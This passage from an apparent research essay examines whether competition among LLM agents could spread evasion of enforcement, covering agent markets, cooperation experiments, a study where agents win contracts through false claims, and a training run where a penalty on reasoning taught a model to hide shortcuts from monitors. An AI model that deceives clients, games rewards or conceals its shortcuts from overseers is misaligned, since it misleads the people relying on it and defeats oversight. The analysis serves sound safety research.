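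Selection was strong in both markets. In the market that fined wrong answers, an agent that got 37% of answers right would lose an average of 215 units a round and go bankrupt in about five rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens would lose 209 units a round.

The changes under random replacement could be due to chance, but they suggest that rewriting a prompt tends to make agents write more and answer more accurately. Rewriting may therefore explain part of the improvement in the first market, but it can't explain the collapse in the second, which went in the opposite direction.

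In the first market, enforcement was perfect, because the researchers knew the right answers and fined every mistake. In the second, nobody enforced accuracy, so agents had nothing to evade. Real customers would often pay for tokens and catch only some of the mistakes. Suppose a careful agent writes 443 tokens and gets 6% of answers wrong, while a hasty one writes 160 tokens and gets 90% wrong, as the average agents did at the end of the two markets. If customers impose the 500-unit fine on a share p of wrong answers, the expected losses per answer are

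careful agent: 443 + 0.06 × 500p

hasty agent: 160 + 0.9 × 500p

The careful agent does better only if customers catch more than 67% of mistakes. If they catch 80%, the careful agent loses 467 units and the hasty agent loses 520. But if a hasty agent could make its mistakes look plausible enough that customers caught only half of them, it would lose 385. Copying the most profitable agents would then spread mistakes that customers find hard to detect.

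### When cooperation spreads

Selection doesn't always favour selfish agents. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier study by Willis and colleagues, in which agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and successful strategies spread. In populations that started with a balanced mix, cooperative strategies usually won.

The underlying model can also affect whether cooperation grows or declines. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a donation game and the more successful half survived into each new generation. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running on GPT-4o. It isn't clear how much of the change came from competition, because the experiment couldn't separate the effect of selection from the models' tendency to write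 more cooperative or less cooperative strategies each time.

### Winning contracts with false claims

In a repeated game, partners can respond to an agent's past behaviour, but the clients in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) could judge agents only by their claims. Agents running on six language models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. The client, also a language model, chose a winner without knowing the bidders' true abilities. An auditing agent, which ran on the same model as the client but knew their abilities, counted the false claims.

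The agents lied from the start, making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions when each submitted a single bid and the instructions didn't mention deception. They lied more when explicitly permitted to deceive, but won about as often.

The researchers then let each agent review a session and rewrite its own instructions. Where deception was allowed, agents running on Qwen3-Max made more false claims after the rewrite, and their win rate rose from 12% to 56%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare alternatives can't spread among deceptive agents. The experiment doesn't test this, because agents revised their instructions only once and successful agents didn't replace unsuccessful ones. It does suggest that agents can quickly learn to satisfy a client who judges them by their claims, without getting better at the work.

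### A penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google provides more direct evidence that monitoring can select for concealment. Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how, in this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning.

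According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model used 61% fewer words associated with cheating by the end of the run. But signs of cheating in its solutions had increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, while the number left out would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would detect slightly fewer shortcuts, although the number it missed had roughly quadrupled.

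If a model takes the same shortcut in two attempts at a task and mentions it in only one, a penalty on the reasoning gives the other attempt a higher score, so training makes the model less likely to mention the shortcut. The model can therefore become more secretive without intending to hide anything. The cost of hiding, k, is close to zero here because the model only has to leave something out.

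Google also examined a similar run in which the penalty no longer affected the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also made the model cheat more.

Google was training one model in this run, and selection acted on the model's attempts at tasks, so the run doesn't show competition between agents. No agent took customers or resources from another, and nobody copied an agent because it had succeeded. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures and notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the same penalty might have less effect on other models.

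The result is still a problem for the argument from domestication. Google had full control over which behaviour training reinforced, but the training favoured silence about shortcuts because it penalised mentioning them as well as taking them. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Written reasoning is more likely to remain a useful sign of cheating if training doesn't penalise models for revealing it.

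### What would have to be true of deployed agents

For competition to spread evasion among agents that companies actually use, five conditions would have to hold:

- **Variation.** Some agents escape enforcement more often than others because of how they work, and not just by luck.
- **Inheritance.** New agents keep the features that help with evasion. This is easy if companies copy prompts or trained models.
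- **Advantage.** Evasion brings in more than it costs, including any business that agents lose when someone discovers it.
- **Selection on a sign.** The people or programs that choose which agents to copy can see profits or ratings, but not how the agents achieved them.
- **Time.** Evaders spread before developers notice and retrain or withdraw them.

Each of the experiments above leaves out at least one part of this process. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment included inheritance and competition, but no enforcement to evade. Ying and colleagues' agents could fool their clients, but successful agents left no copies. In Google's run, the use of a monitor favoured concealment, but within one model rather than between competing models.

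The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is an evader, and the ratio of evaders to other agents grows by 10% each time companies review which agents to keep. Evaders would become the majority after 97 reviews, which would take almost two years if the reviews were weekly. Companies might replace the underlying model before then.

Replacing an agent's model wouldn't necessarily remove its evasion. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, agents inherited only their prompts, and a company could give its old prompts to a new model. Companies also copy from one another. Boudry and Friederich argue that this copying makes AI evolution less like natural selection, because it blurs the lines of descent. But it could help evasion spread much faster, since other companies could model thousands of agents on an evasive one before anyone discovered why it was so profitable.
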